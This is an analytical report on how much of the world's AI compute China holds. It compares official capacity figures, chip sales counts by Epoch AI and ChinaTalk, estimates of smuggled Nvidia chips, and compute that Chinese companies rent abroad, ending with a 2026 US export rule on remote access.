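Private forecasts for the end of 2025 were much lower than the official result. IDC expected 1,037 EFLOPS, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated 875 EFLOPS in a company filing published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX). The forecasters may have underestimated demand, counted different chips, or both.

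If China added capacity in late 2025 at the pace of early 2026, about 600 of the 802 EFLOPS were new and about 200 came from better counting. If IDC's forecast was right, only about 250 were new. In either case, the machines added by better counting already existed in June, so the June figure was too low and China's true growth was steadier than the series suggests.

### Converting 1,590 EFLOPS to H100e

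The conversion divides the total by an H100's speed on the same basis:

1,590,000 PFLOPS ÷ 0.99 PFLOPS ≈ 1.6 million H100e

The result depends on what the companies reported.

| If the 1,590 EFLOPS are | H100's speed on that basis (PFLOPS) | China's total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 0.99 | 1.6 million |
| 16-bit, skipping zeros | 1.98 | 0.8 million |
| 8-bit, dense | 1.98 | 0.8 million |
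| 8-bit, skipping zeros | 3.96 | 0.4 million |
| 32-bit, ordinary | 0.067 | 24 million |

The figure in the last row is impossible because it exceeds the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counts for the whole world. The first row matches the stated precision and is the best reading. Some companies may have reported 8-bit speeds, either by mistake or to make their capacity look larger. If a quarter of the total came from such reports, the true figure would be 1.4 million H100e.

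The total could be lower in Epoch AI's unit, which uses 8-bit speeds. If half of China's capacity came from chips with no faster 8-bit mode, 1,590 EFLOPS would equal 1.2 million H100e.

Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported a capacity of 1,882 EFLOPS for March 2026. This converts to 1.9 million H100e, or 9% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide for the same month. If the official figure were in 8-bit speeds, the share would be under 5%. ChinaTalk's two estimates, one based on chip supply and one on demand, are higher than the official total, at about 2.8 million H100e each.

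### Wu Hequan's 21%

Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave a much higher share at a computing conference in Langfang in September 2026. Wu said China had 21% of global computing capacity and the United States 46%, and predicted that China would reach 30% by 2030. Li Xuanmin (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reports the numbers without a source or a definition.

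These figures look like an update to shares that Chinese officials have cited for years. In 2022, China Daily cited MIIT as saying that China had 27% of the world's computing power in 2021, and the newspaper put the US share at 31%. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) gives China's share as 26% in June 2024.

The figure probably comes from CAICT's index of total computing power, which includes the ordinary servers that run websites, payments and company databases. CAICT's 2021 *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* estimates general computing from servers in mainland China and leaves out personal computers and phones. The 2022 edition, translated by CSET, cites cumulative shipments of more than 19.6 million general-purpose servers and 500,000 AI servers. That is about 39 ordinary servers for every AI server, although an AI server is far faster.

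CAICT put the world's total computing power at 1,397 EFLOPS in 2023, with AI making up just over 30%. *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告* (2025), a report by a Chinese data-centre industry association, includes these figures and gives China's share of total computing power as 33%. Chinese estimates differ widely even for computing of all kinds.

Wu's figure reveals very little about AI compute. Suppose AI makes up 30% of the world's computing power and China has 10% of that part. China would then need about 26% of the rest to reach 21% overall:

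(0.3 × 10%) + (0.7 × 26%) ≈ 21%

If China had 5% of the world's AI compute, it would need 28% of all other compute to reach 21% of the total. If it had 15%, it would need 24%. Both are possible, so the 21% figure can't be used to choose among the estimates of China's AI share. AI's share of total compute has probably grown since 2023, which would explain why the US share in these figures rose from 31% to 46% while China's fell.

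### The "6,000 times" claim

A South China Morning Post article from April 2026, by contrast, suggested that China had a vast hidden reserve of computing power. The article, which The Star reprinted as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), compares MIIT's 1,882 EFLOPS with the Chinese machines on the Top500 list of supercomputers. The 6,000-fold ratio implies that those machines had a combined speed of about 0.31 EFLOPS.

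The two numbers measure different things. The Top500 ranks individual machines by how fast they solve a set of equations at 64-bit precision. MIIT's figure is a national total of AI capacity. CAICT states it at 16-bit precision, and it appears to be based on chips' rated speeds. The article itself states that the figures are not directly comparable and estimates that 1,882 EFLOPS would be 120 to 230 EFLOPS by the Top500's standard. That adjustment alone cuts the ratio from 6,000 to between 380 and 730.

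Even the adjusted figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumption that AI chips are 8 to 16 times slower in 64-bit calculations than in 16-bit ones, which is about right for an H100. An H20 is nearly 150 times slower, because Nvidia left it with very little 64-bit capacity.

The list was also a poor measure of China's supercomputers. Jack Dongarra, one of the list's founders, told the South China Morning Post in 2023 that China's exascale machines, which reach at least 1 EFLOPS, had never appeared on it. The systems in China's own top 100 ranking totaled 1.406 EFLOPS in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024*. With that total, the "6,000 times" figure would fall to about 1,300 times.

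In June 2026, the Chinese machine LineShine took first place in the Top500. Jon Peddie Research reports that it draws about 42 megawatts and performs 52 billion operations per second per watt, which works out to roughly 2.2 EFLOPS. Adding it to the earlier machines lowers the ratio by seven-eighths, to about 750, but China's AI compute barely changed because LineShine has no GPUs and is comparatively ordinary at AI work.

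The same method would also produce a very large ratio for the United States. Colossus 2 alone had about 1,100 EFLOPS at 16 bits in August 2026, roughly 600 times the Top500 speed of El Capitan, the fastest American supercomputer on the list. China keeps some supercomputers off public rankings, but it never hid the 1,882 EFLOPS, which a vice-minister announced at a press conference.

### Reasons to overstate and understate

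Local officials have good reasons to report high numbers. Chongqing's government has to more than triple its computing capacity from 30 EFLOPS in 2025 to meet its 2027 target, and it can count machines in Xinjiang towards that target. Shanghai's sharing platform includes capacity in Xinjiang and Hunan, and about 15% of the capacity on Wuxi's platform is outside the city. Adding up these local figures would count some chips twice.

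City figures have other problems. Shenzhen's 62 EFLOPS in March 2025 included sites still under construction. CAICT cites more than 33 EFLOPS for Beijing at the end of 2024, but the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) reports that the city added 38 EFLOPS in 2025 to reach 60, which implies only 22 at the end of 2024.

The census has some protection against this. Companies report each facility directly, can't normally change the data afterwards and are responsible for errors. Shanghai has also promised, in its notice, to trace bad data to its source. Counting by site avoids double counting from shared platforms, provided officials leave planned and unfinished sites out of the national total.

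Chip owners may also have reasons to underreport. They state on the census form how many chips a site has and how many are Chinese, which could expose smuggled Nvidia hardware. Tao reports that new guidelines require data centres with government support to use only Chinese chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects under way. An owner that wants to keep both its subsidy and its Nvidia chips has a motive to leave those chips off the form. This might be one reason the official total is below ChinaTalk's estimates.

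The government can check part of the total by monitoring sites directly. In December 2025 its platform could monitor 857 EFLOPS (Gao 2025, *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*), just over half of the year-end total. By July 2026 the share in a live national database had reached 70%, according to remarks by Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory, on the investor site Webull. Monitoring can show that a site is running, but it may not show whether the owner described the chips correctly.

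The official figures imply an unlikely drop in capacity outside the eight hubs. In December 2025 officials said the hubs held 80% of China's intelligent computing power, which left about 318 EFLOPS elsewhere. By June 2026 the hubs' reported share was nearly 90% of a total of 2,400 EFLOPS, which left about 240 EFLOPS or slightly more. Capacity outside the hubs is unlikely to have fallen by around a quarter during a shortage, so officials may have reclassified some sites or changed which ones they count.

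The official total is therefore more useful as a rough estimate of the level in 2026 than as a measure of growth in 2025. It is also the only estimate that can draw on reports from owners across the country. The census forms record the number and origin of the chips at each site. These data would settle much of the uncertainty about China's share, but Shanghai's notice forbids companies to disclose them to any outside organisation or person.

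## Counting the chips China bought legally or made

Outsiders can estimate China's AI compute from chip companies' sales, since they can't see China's census forms. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk counted more Chinese makers that month, and its figures for the same kinds of purchase come to almost 7%. Both shares cover only chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made, so they exclude smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

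### From company revenue to chip counts

Nvidia rarely says how many chips of each type it has sold, so Epoch AI works backwards from its accounts:

chips sold = revenue from the chip ÷ average price

The H20 is the easiest chip to count because Nvidia designed it for China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025, at an average price that Epoch estimates at about $11,400. That makes about 400,000 chips, or 60,000 H100e. Reported prices that year ranged from $10,000 to $13,000, so the count could be anywhere from 354,000 to 460,000. Nvidia also sold about $500 million of H20s to a customer outside China, but at the average price those would be only 6,600 H100e.

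Nvidia sold the older A100 worldwide, so China's share is harder to estimate. Epoch AI assumes Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of all A100s before the October 2022 controls. For the A800 and H800, it starts from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was 19% while those chips were on sale. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in general-purpose AI chips, disclosed $390 million of Chinese sales of its MI308X in 2025. At $12,000 each, that is 32,500 chips.

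Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, reported selling 117,436 chips in 2025, including small ones for cameras and other devices. Epoch AI estimated from revenue that about 7,200 were small chips, which leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's data-centre chip. Adding 25,000 from 2024 and counting each as 0.26 of an H100 gives about 35,000 H100e.

### Estimates of Huawei's output

Huawei matters far more to this count than Cambricon but discloses far less, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. For 2024, most of them agree on 400,000 to 450,000 Ascend 910Bs, though the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. For 2025, they disagree about how far Huawei had moved to the stronger 910C. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 910Bs and 653,000 910Cs, while the brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. At the usual conversion factors, SemiAnalysis's projection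 comes to about 550,000 H100e and Bernstein's to about 390,000.

The US Commerce Department gave a much lower figure of 200,000 Ascend chips in total, or at most 154,000 H100e. It may have counted only chips made entirely in China. If it counted everything Huawei sold, China's share of world compute would be below 4%. Epoch used figures of 200,000 for the 910B and 600,000 for the 910C, close to those from SemiAnalysis, because SemiAnalysis had published the most detail. This gives 530,000 H100e for 2025, on top of 180,000 for 2024.

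Two checks favour the higher figure. IDC counted 812,000 Huawei chips shipped in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That is about twice the 400,000 that Huawei was reportedly aiming for. (It also makes the 800,000 H100e of Huawei chips in the *AI 2027* scenario look less excessive than the target did.)

ChinaTalk's count of 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs can also be checked against the supply of parts. A 910B uses one die, the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a 910C uses two, so those chips would need 1.9 million dies. TSMC made more than 2 million 910B dies for Huawei's intermediaries, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI, so Huawei had enough even without SMIC's output. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory as the bottleneck.

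### Epoch AI's 5% and the 20 million world total

Epoch AI's median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. AMD's chips add about 22,000, and Huawei's add 710,000:

400,000 + 22,000 + 710,000 ≈ 1.13 million H100e

The world total is about 20 million, so China's share is between 5% and 6%. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a similar Chinese stock of about 1.2 million H100e, because it describes nearly 300,000 H100e as roughly a quarter of what China had bought legally or made.

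"China" here means companies based in mainland China, whether private or state-owned. Epoch AI assigns every Huawei chip to these companies and assumes that Huawei sold all the chips it made, which may not be true. Huawei's exports are probably small, because most foreign buyers can get better American chips and the US government has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could bring penalties. Smuggled Nvidia chips are included in the world total, since Nvidia recorded the sales, but they are listed under other owners.

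Most of the world total is American-designed chips, so an error in counting them changes China's share even if the Chinese count is right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* originally put the total at more than 15 million H100e. Later that January, Epoch raised its estimate of Google's TPU compute by 36%, as You, Somala and Edelman (2025) record in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*. Epoch had also assumed that Amazon owned 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, until Amazon disclosed 1.4 million. Correcting this removed about 700,000 H100e from the world total, equal to well over half of China's stock by this count.

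Nvidia has provided one direct check on Epoch AI's model. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Using Huang's figures instead would add roughly 850,000 H100 equivalents to the world total and lower China's share from 5.7% to 5.4%.

### ChinaTalk's count by chip

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought over 460,000 H100e legally from foreign companies, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. It puts Chinese-made chips at about 904,000 H100e, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Together these make up about half of its 2.8 million total, and the rest is smuggled or rented.

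| Chip or maker | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | 5% |
| Nvidia A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 | 11% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 | 16% |
| AMD (two models) | 36,000 | 22,000 | 2% |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 | 15% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 | 36% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 71,000 | 5% |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 3% |
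| Hygon | 160,000 | 27,000 | 2% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 26,000 | 2% |
| Five smaller Chinese makers | 195,000 | 37,000 | 3% |
| Total | about 4.4 million | about 1.37 million | 100% |

The H20 accounts for a third of the chips but a sixth of the compute. The 910C accounts for 15% of the chips and 36% of the compute, so an error in its count or rating affects the compute total more than an error in any other row. The five smaller makers are Iluvatar, Enflame, Moore Threads, MetaX and Biren.

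AMD's row looks odd because it counts each MI308X as 0.66 of an H100, while the H20, which was made to meet the same limits, counts as 0.15. A lower factor for the MI308X would barely change the total, because AMD's row is such a small part of it.

The range for Chinese-made chips extends much further below the estimate than above it because it is unclear how to convert Huawei's chips into H100e and, to a lesser degree, how many there are. At the low end of both ranges, China would have 955,000 H100e, or 4.8% of the world total, and at the high end it would have 1.67 million, or 8.4%.

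### Reconciling the two counts

The totals differ by about 240,000 H100e, and most of that comes from the smaller Chinese makers.

| Source of compute (H100e) | Epoch AI | ChinaTalk |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, official sales | 400,000 | 441,000 |
| AMD | 22,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 701,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | not counted | 204,000 |
| Total | 1.13 million | 1.37 million |
| Share of 20 million | 5.7% | 6.8% |

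The Nvidia estimates may differ because of A100s sold in 2020 and 2021. ChinaTalk counts from the chip's release in 2020, while Epoch AI starts in 2022 because older chips are near the end of their working lives.

ChinaTalk took its Nvidia, AMD and Huawei figures from Epoch's data and added an estimate for the other Chinese makers. The close match on Huawei is therefore not independent confirmation. If Epoch has overestimated the number of 910Cs, both totals are too high by about the same amount.

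### Smaller makers and weaker cards

Nine smaller makers sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei, but each chip has on average only 0.17 times the computing power of an H100. Including them raises China's share of world AI compute by one percentage point. Epoch AI has since added Cambricon to its sales database, which covers about a sixth of the gap. Epoch AI still omits the other eight and several American makers, and judges that all the chips it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's AI compute. If they accounted for the full 10%, the world total would be about 22 million H100 equivalents, and China's 1.37 million would be 6.2% of it.

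The estimates for individual companies are rough. IDC counted about 116,000 Cambricon chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. That is very close to Cambricon's own total. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives 142,000. The difference between the IDC and Cunningham figures is small, at less than 7,000 H100e.

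IDC's figures for foreign chips are harder to explain. Tom's Hardware reports that IDC counted 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China in 2025, more than ChinaTalk counts for all years combined. IDC also counted 160,000 AMD cards, which would have cost $1.9 billion at the MI308X's price, about five times the sales AMD disclosed.

IDC's count probably includes cheaper cards that neither of the other counts covers, and some of its Nvidia cards may have entered China unofficially. Known H20 sales account for roughly 500,000 of the 2.2 million. If each of the other 1.7 million were as fast as an H20, they would add 255,000 H100e and raise China's share from 6.8% to about 8%. Cheap cards may well be slower, so 8% is a high estimate for legal purchases and domestic chips. Still, judging by IDC's data, 5% is more likely to be too low than too high on this point.

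### Retired chips

Both counts include retired chips. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years, so some of those sold in 2022 have probably been retired already.

Retiring old chips has little effect on China's share because it shrinks the world total too. If every A100 in the world had stopped working, China would lose 62,000 H100e. Assuming China bought 15% of all A100s, the world would lose about 415,000 H100e, and China's share would fall only from 6.8% to 6.7%. The true effect could be smaller, since Chinese owners can't easily replace old Nvidia chips and so have more reason to keep them running.

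### How fast Huawei's chips are in use

Huawei's chips supply just over half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count, and both counts use the chips' rated speed without adjusting for actual performance. The best-known test of Huawei's 910C is by DeepSeek, whose researchers found that the chip performs 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

That result could mean 60% of the H100's rated speed or 60% of its measured speed. Epoch AI applied the 60% to the rated 16-bit speed, which gives 593 trillion operations per second, or about 80% of the 910C's own maximum. H100s also fall short of their rated speed and reach 700 to 750 trillion in SemiAnalysis benchmarks, so on the first reading a 910C does about 80% to 85% of the work an H100 does in practice. That is slightly better than the 0.77 used in the counts. If DeepSeek instead compared the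 measured speeds of both chips, the right factor is 0.6.

A 910C's speed depends even more on the job it does than on the test used to measure it. Cunningham points out that the 910C has no built-in support for FP8, the 8-bit format DeepSeek uses for training. DeepSeek can use the chip to run finished models by converting them to 8-bit whole numbers, but not to train in FP8. A 910C that trains with 16-bit numbers runs at half the speed used in the counts.

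Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 does eight to ten times as much training work as a 910C, and three to five times as much inference as an Ascend. These estimates come from an engineering model rather than side-by-side tests, but the training figure is easy to reproduce. A GB300 at eight bits is rated about 6.3 times as fast as a 910C at sixteen bits. Huawei reported using about 30% of its chips' rated speed in a large training run, while Dean assumes 40% for training in general. Adjusting for this difference raises the ratio to 8.4.

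The table below shows ChinaTalk's count with each of these factors applied to the 910C and every other chip left unchanged. A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s, its rated figure.

| Basis for comparison | One 910C in H100e | China's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 8-bit speed | 0.77 | 6.8% |
| Inference, by Cunningham's estimate | 0.50–0.83 | 6.0–7.0% |
| DeepSeek's test, both chips at work | 0.60 | 6.3% |
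| No speed gain at eight bits | about 0.4 | 5.6% |
| Training, by Cunningham's estimate | 0.25–0.31 | 5.2–5.4% |

Even the largest of these discounts lowers China's share by less than two percentage points, because nearly two-thirds of the compute comes from other chips. If the 910B has the same weakness in training, the share falls slightly further, to just under 5%.

Software problems make Huawei's chips harder to use, and no conversion factor reflects this. Huawei introduced its programming tools in 2019, twelve years after Nvidia's, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation, according to Epoch AI. Huawei has sent engineers to help large customers move their programs to its chips. ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei's chips for inference and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

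A big cluster of weak Chinese chips can nevertheless train a large model. Meituan, a food delivery company, reported in 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. It said that each chip had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and suggests the 910B or something similar. Cunningham calculates that the run needed about 10^25 operations and could have taken 33 days. Cunningham finds Meituan's account technically plausible, though outsiders can't verify it. At the usual rating, 50,000 910Bs are only 17,000 H100e. Meituan hasn't disclosed how efficient the training run was.

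### A growing stock and a falling share

China's stock of legal and domestic chips roughly doubled in 2025, to 1.13 million H100e. On Epoch's figures, Huawei added 530,000 H100e that year, and the last H20s and AMD's chips added about 90,000. Subtracting these additions from the total leaves about 510,000 at the end of 2024.

The world's stock grew faster. Epoch AI reports that it tripled in 2025, which would mean it started the year at about 6.7 million H100e. On that figure, China's share fell from between 7% and 8% to under 6%, because China received less than 5% of the year's new compute. The size of the fall depends on that tripling. If the world's stock had only doubled, from 10 million to 20 million, China's share would have started the year at about 5% and would not have fallen. Epoch AI also finds that China's share has decreased over time, which is consistent with the world's stock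 growing faster.

The compute China added by buying chips legally or making them grew about 1.9-fold, from roughly 330,000 H100e in 2024 to 620,000 in 2025, while Epoch AI puts worldwide growth at 2.5-fold a year. Huawei's output nearly tripled, but official H20 sales stopped in April. Epoch AI also found that the five largest American cloud and internet companies raised their combined share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025.

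Neither count includes any H200 sales, which could have filled the gap left by the H20. In August 2026, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) still considered successful H200 shipments to China highly uncertain, and it expected Chinese makers to take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market that year.

Epoch AI's customs-based measure, released in October 2026, puts China's share at about 10%. This doesn't mean the share has recovered since the April estimate, because the new measure counts chips by where they ended up, while the April estimate counts them by who bought them through official channels. If Nvidia sold a chip to a firm in Singapore and it later reached Shanghai, only the newer method would count it as China's, so smuggling probably explains much of the difference.

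## Smuggled chips and computing rented abroad

Chips that Chinese companies bought legally or made themselves account for about 7% of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips raise China's share to 9% or 10%, and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad raise it to about 14%. Both additions are far less certain than the counts based on sales, because smugglers hide their deals and cloud companies don't publish who rents from them.

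### Simulating the trade in 2024

The most widely used estimate is that around 140,000 AI chips entered China in 2024 in breach of US export controls. It comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist had plenty of evidence that the trade was large, but no count of the chips. Six news outlets had reported smuggling totalling tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist consider that data patchy and probably unreliable.

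They turned this evidence into an estimate with a Monte Carlo simulation, which combines several uncertain numbers. The analyst gives each number a range and decides how likely each value in the range is. A computer picks a value for each number at random, works out the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

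Epoch AI later built a similar model. For 2024, it multiplies the number of sellers in China (probably 38 to 150) by the number of chips each one handles in a year (probably 204 to 12,000). One trial might combine 60 sellers with 900 chips each, for a total of 54,000. If both inputs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the median is just under 120,000 chips and the 90% range is about 19,000 to 740,000. CNAS's own 90% range, according to ChinaTalk, is about 17,500 to 780,000.

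Most of that width comes from a single guess, the number of chips a typical seller handles. Narrowing the range requires better information about sellers, not more trials.

CNAS also estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. The 10% figure now looks low, because later sales counts suggest that China gained about 330,000 H100e from legal purchases and its own factories that year. Epoch AI converts CNAS's estimate of smuggled chips to 103,000 H100e, which would be nearly a quarter of the combined total.

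### The Supermicro case and ChinaTalk's 452,000

ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure for 2024 and ran its own 200,000-trial simulation for 2025. The simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100e. US prosecutors then charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting about $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. ChinaTalk responded by raising the simulation's lower limit on smuggling, which raised the median to 312,000, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000.

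A higher minimum can raise the median without changing the highest result. Suppose five trials give 100,000, 180,000, 240,000, 330,000 and 600,000, for a median of 240,000. If new evidence rules out anything below 150,000, the computer has to replace the lowest result. If the new result is 350,000, the median rises to 330,000.

One case therefore raised the estimate by 30%, and another large one could do the same. This one could also turn out to be smaller than it first appeared. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of servers in China, although prosecutors allege that most of the rest went there too. Epoch converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100e and the $510 million to about 29,000.

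ChinaTalk's total for the two years is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. This counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as a full H100, although CNAS assumed in its model that about a third were A100s, which are less than a third as fast. Using Epoch's conversion for 2024 would lower the total to about 415,000.

### Epoch AI's 660,000

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, by modeling how chips leave legitimate trade outside China and how they reach buyers inside it. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the two estimates should be roughly the same.

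Epoch first listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nine-tenths of that compute. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. The missing 50,000 would amount to about 111,000 H100e.

Epoch then reduced the total for allegations that may be false or overstated, and increased it for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Taking the middle of each range gives a rough version of the calculation. Counting three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases leaves about 190,000 H100e. Epoch also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate and that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of all smuggling:

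190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

The full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million at a rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured this rate for chips. Epoch based its figure partly on estimates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. If very large schemes are the easiest to find, the share of chips detected could be well above 25% even if most small sellers go undetected.

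For the second step, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers by chips per seller, as CNAS had done, and assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averaged the two models' results, with more weight on the alleged cases, to reach a final estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

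Averaging the two models produced a narrower range than either gave alone. That is justified only if the models' errors are unrelated, but the models share some evidence. Both use press reports on several smugglers, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale in China may be the same ones that prosecutors say left Supermicro. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

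| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100e, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 | 103,000 | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 140,000 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

(Epoch's yearly medians don't add up exactly to its total, because medians of skewed ranges don't add.)

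Epoch's estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2025 is 30% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its estimate of their compute is 54% higher because it assumes that about half were Nvidia's newer Blackwells. Epoch estimates that China has about a tenth as many smuggled chips as legal and Chinese-made ones, but that the smuggled chips have almost half as much compute because they are much more powerful.

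### Malaysian and Chinese trade records

Customs data provide a check that doesn't depend on indictments or interviews with sellers. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would produce this pattern, because exporters have much more reason than importers to misreport a shipment. American rules restrict the export, but selling the chips inside China is not illegal. At the prices Epoch uses for reported smuggling cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy between 140,000 and 210,000 H100e, roughly a fifth to a third of Epoch's median estimate.

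Trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and some of the servers may not have contained AI chips. But a gap this large on one route makes totals far below 200,000 H100e hard to believe. The gap doesn't rule out the higher estimates, because it covers only servers that Chinese customs recorded as coming from Malaysia.

C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, similarly concluded from six months of government records that the true volume of diverted chips is almost certainly higher than it could document.

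### How much computing Chinese companies rent abroad

Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company, so the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad do not add to China's share of compute in those data. They still greatly expand what Chinese developers can do, at least until a contract ends or a government blocks the service.

Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100 equivalents (H100e). Carnegie also found that Chinese customers had made five- to seven-year reservations for much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia.

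ChinaTalk estimates the total at 1.026 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation gives each known project a range of sizes. The largest uncertainty among these is a ByteDance cluster run with Oracle in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk also includes ranges for Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia and for data centres in the United States, Europe and other parts of Asia. It then multiplies the result to allow for unreported deals. It calls this "the mother of all uncertainties", and the multiplier is little more than a guess.

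King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set a much wider range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The two ends answer different questions. The lower one adds up the rentals that journalists have reported. The upper one is all the compute that Chinese companies could conceivably be renting, and King reached it by subtraction:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| AI chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 | about 20 million |
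| Without sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | about 16 million |
| Without the compute that leading American AI developers use | about 11 million |
| Without other chips that aren't available to rent | about 9 million |

The true figure could be 9 million only if Chinese companies rented every chip on the open market. King thinks it is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's separate estimate, based on demand, puts all the compute China uses at about 2.8 million H100e, which also rules out a figure near 9 million.

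King calculates that even a modest amount of renting, 670,000 H100e, could raise China's compute by over 60%. This implies a starting stock of about 1.1 million H100e, which excludes smuggled chips. If that stock also included the 660,000 smuggled H100e that Epoch estimates, the same amount of renting would raise China's compute by less than 40%.

Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. ChinaTalk, however, argues that Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips abroad for large training runs because of latency, the delay as data travels between countries. A reader replied under the article that this delay shouldn't prevent training, and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader has the better argument, because the constant exchange of data in a training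 run happens between chips inside the remote data centre, and engineers in China only need to send instructions and collect results.

### What cloud companies don't disclose

Cloud companies could resolve much of this uncertainty, since they bill their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would answer. King found no sign that providers give the figure to the US government either. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, but it hasn't taken effect.

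IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. These reports might reveal some suspicious customers, but they wouldn't provide a total for Chinese rentals, because most were legal at the time and providers would have had no misuse to report.

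### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A new rule from BIS, the agency that runs US export controls, changed US law on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers Chinese-owned subsidiaries elsewhere. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip exports.

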